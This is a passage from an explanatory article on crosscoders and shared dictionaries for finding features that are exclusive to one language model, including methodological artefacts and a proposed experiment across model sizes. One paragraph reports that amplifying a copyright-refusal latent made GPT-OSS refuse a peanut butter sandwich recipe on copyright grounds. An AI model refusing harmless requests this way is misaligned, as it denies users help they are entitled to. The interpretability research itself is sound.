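We also cannot apply the cosine shortcut directly to dictionaries from two models. Larger models are usually wider, and cosine similarity is only defined for vectors of the same length. Even when the widths are equal, the same direction can represent different things in different models.

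### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary from both models' activations on the same text. Each latent has one value for each piece of text but two directions, one for each model. For models A and B, the reconstructions are

x̂(A) = Σ f_j d_j(A) + b(A)

x̂(B) = Σ f_j d_j(B) + b(B),

where f_j is the value of latent j, and d_j(A) and d_j(B) are its directions. The lengths of the two directions show how much each model's reconstruction relies on the latent:

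R_j = |d_j(A)| / (|d_j(A)| + |d_j(B)|).

A value of 1 means only model A's reconstruction uses the latent, 0 means only model B's does, and 0.5 means both use it equally.

The models may split text into tokens differently. One might treat "1989" as a single token, while the other splits it into "198" and "9". Researchers therefore match stretches of text that are the same in both models and use the activations at the last token of each stretch.

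Researchers had used crosscoders mainly to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied them to models with different architectures. Training a crosscoder reduces the combined reconstruction error of both models, which favours shared latents. In a comparison of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most skewed towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

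Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model. In their main experiments, 6,554 of the 131,072 latents (5%) could contribute only to model A's reconstruction, another 6,554 only to model B's, and the rest to both.

The first test used artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated crosscoder found more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also wrongly labelled more latents as exclusive.

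The correct answers aren't known for real models, so the researchers tested whether a latent's effect could be transferred from one model to the other. They fitted a linear map between the two models' activations without using the crosscoder. They then added the latent's direction to the first model's activations and the mapped direction to the second's, and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate how similarly the two models' responses changed. Dedicated latents failed to transfer more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most skewed latents did.

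The method found a latent exclusive to Qwen that controlled how closely the model's answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one exclusive to Llama that promoted American exceptionalism. In a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a latent exclusive to GPT-OSS controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted material. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

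The Communist Party latent appeared in all five training runs the researchers compared, and the American exceptionalism latent in four. But most latents in the exclusive groups did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

These results don't measure how much one model has learned that another hasn't, because the researchers set the 5% share of exclusive latents in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that an exclusive latent means a difference in representation. Llama may well have learned the Communist Party's positions without having a single direction for them that corresponds to Qwen's. GPT-OSS has more parameters than the DeepSeek model, but the two also differ in design and developer, so we can't attribute their differences to size.

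### The same models with shared or one-sided features

The share of features that appear exclusive also depends heavily on the method. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained one dictionary on four models of about 1 billion parameters from different families, and all four used most of the latents about equally. Earlier methods, applied to the same models, produced mostly one-sided latents, meaning that for at least one pair of models, nearly all of a latent's use came from one model in the pair.

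Part of this sharing comes from the training, which rewards latents whose values in one model can also reconstruct another model's activations. But the shared dictionary lost little accuracy, explaining 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When 128 latents were selected using each model's activations independently, an average of 59 appeared in all four selections.

A shared latent can still play a different role in each model. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly latents were tied to the models' inputs and outputs, and the scores correlated at only about 0.5 between models. The models were also similar in size, so the study doesn't show whether the same dictionary would fit a much larger model.

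### How a crosscoder can invent exclusive features

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which crosscoders make shared features look exclusive to one model. They compared the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 before and after its training as a chat assistant. The original crosscoder causes both problems by penalising each latent in proportion to its value multiplied by the combined length of its two directions.

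The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has a value of 1, and its true strength is 5 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With a penalty of 1 per unit of length, the crosscoder chooses the length w that minimises

(v − w)² + w,

where v is the true strength. The best length is v − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The latent therefore gets a length of 4.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, and it looks exclusive to the chat model.

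This artefact is a particular problem when comparing models of different sizes. If a small model represents a feature weakly and a large one represents it strongly, the crosscoder can make greater precision look like new knowledge.

The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different latents in each model. In the simplest case, it uses one latent for the base model and another for the chat model. The total penalty is the same as for a single shared latent, so training does not favor merging them. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

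To detect both problems, the researchers measured how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β that minimises

Σ |β f_j d_j(chat) − h(base)|²,

where h(base) is the base model's activation and the sum covers many inputs. They then divided this β by the one they got from the chat model's own activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which problem is responsible. If the missing information is in the error, the cause is shrinkage. If other latents have already reconstructed it, the cause is decoupling.

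Most of the 3,176 latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model in the original crosscoder failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their length, largely avoided both problems, and Jiralerspong and Bricken adopted this method.

The test reuses the chat model's direction in the base model, which makes sense because fine-tuning keeps the width the same and changes most directions only slightly. To compare models of different sizes, researchers would have to fit a new direction in the small model instead. Even then, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

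A crosscoder's dictionary may also leave out some of the difference between two models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares stages of a model's training, trained one crosscoder on the activations of a Pythia model after 1 billion and 4 billion training tokens. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.05 at the earlier stage and 0.18 at the later one. If a crosscoder comparing a smaller and a larger model similarly lost more of the information the larger model uses, it could miss the features that make the larger model better.

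*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Its crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and had significantly fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts models than to the ordinary ones. The paper leaves checking what those features mean to future work, so the count doesn't show that mixture-of-experts models have learned less.

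### Varying the model and the dictionary separately

To find out what a larger model adds, researchers would need to vary model size and dictionary size independently. A model family such as Pythia would suit this, because its models differ in size but were trained on the same text. The experiment needs four comparisons.

| Models compared | Dictionaries compared | Possible reasons for an unmatched latent |
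|---|---|---|
| One model with itself | Same size, different seeds | Chance in training the dictionary |
| One model with itself | Small and large | Finer, combined or previously omitted latents |
| Two of the same size, different seeds | Same size | Chance in training the model and dictionary |
| Small and large | Same size | All of the chance effects, plus model size |

The researchers would then keep the large model's dictionary fixed and enlarge the small model's. If a latent from the large model has a match only in the small model's larger dictionaries, the small model already had the information, but its smaller dictionaries had no room for it. A latent that has no match in any of them is a candidate for something new.

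In an invented example, 30% of the large model's latents have no match in a small-model dictionary of the same size. Doubling the small model's dictionary three times reduces this to 18%, then 13%, then 12%. Repeating the final comparison with two small models that differ only in their seeds leaves 7% of latents without a match. Of the original 30 percentage points, 18 therefore came from the size of the dictionary, 7 could be due to chance, and 5 remain as candidates for new features.

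Directions aren't comparable across models, so two latents would match if their values rise and fall together on the same text. A larger dictionary makes accidental matches more likely, so the researchers should also count the matches that remain when they pair each model's activations with unrelated text. They should keep the number of active latents the same throughout. They should also choose corresponding layers, because Ognev and colleagues found that reading from a different depth changed their results.

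Each remaining candidate needs one more test, because the small model might spread the same information over several latents or represent it too weakly for any latent to capture. Researchers could train several kinds of probe to predict the candidate latent's value from the small model's activations. The results would help show whether the small model represents the feature coarsely or lacks it.

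Ognev and colleagues' work suggests another version of this experiment. They froze a dictionary trained on three models and trained only the parts needed to connect a fourth. Using the latents that the first three models selected, the dictionary explained 94% to 96% as much of the fourth model's variance as a dictionary trained for that model alone. If researchers froze a small model's dictionary and connected a larger model, the shortfall in explained variance would estimate how much of the larger model's activity the small model's features miss. Repeating this with larger dictionaries would show how much of the shortfall was due to the dictionary's size.

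No published study appears to have run the full comparison within one model family. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality* compares separate SAEs for Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, and for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion.

Chen and colleagues, who joined the early layers of GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium, also transferred SAEs between models of different sizes. Training an SAE for a larger model took up to 50% less compute when it started from a smaller model's SAE, which suggests that the two models share many features. But features related to meaning transferred noticeably differently from those related to structure, so an overall measure of similarity could hide a difference in what the larger model represents.
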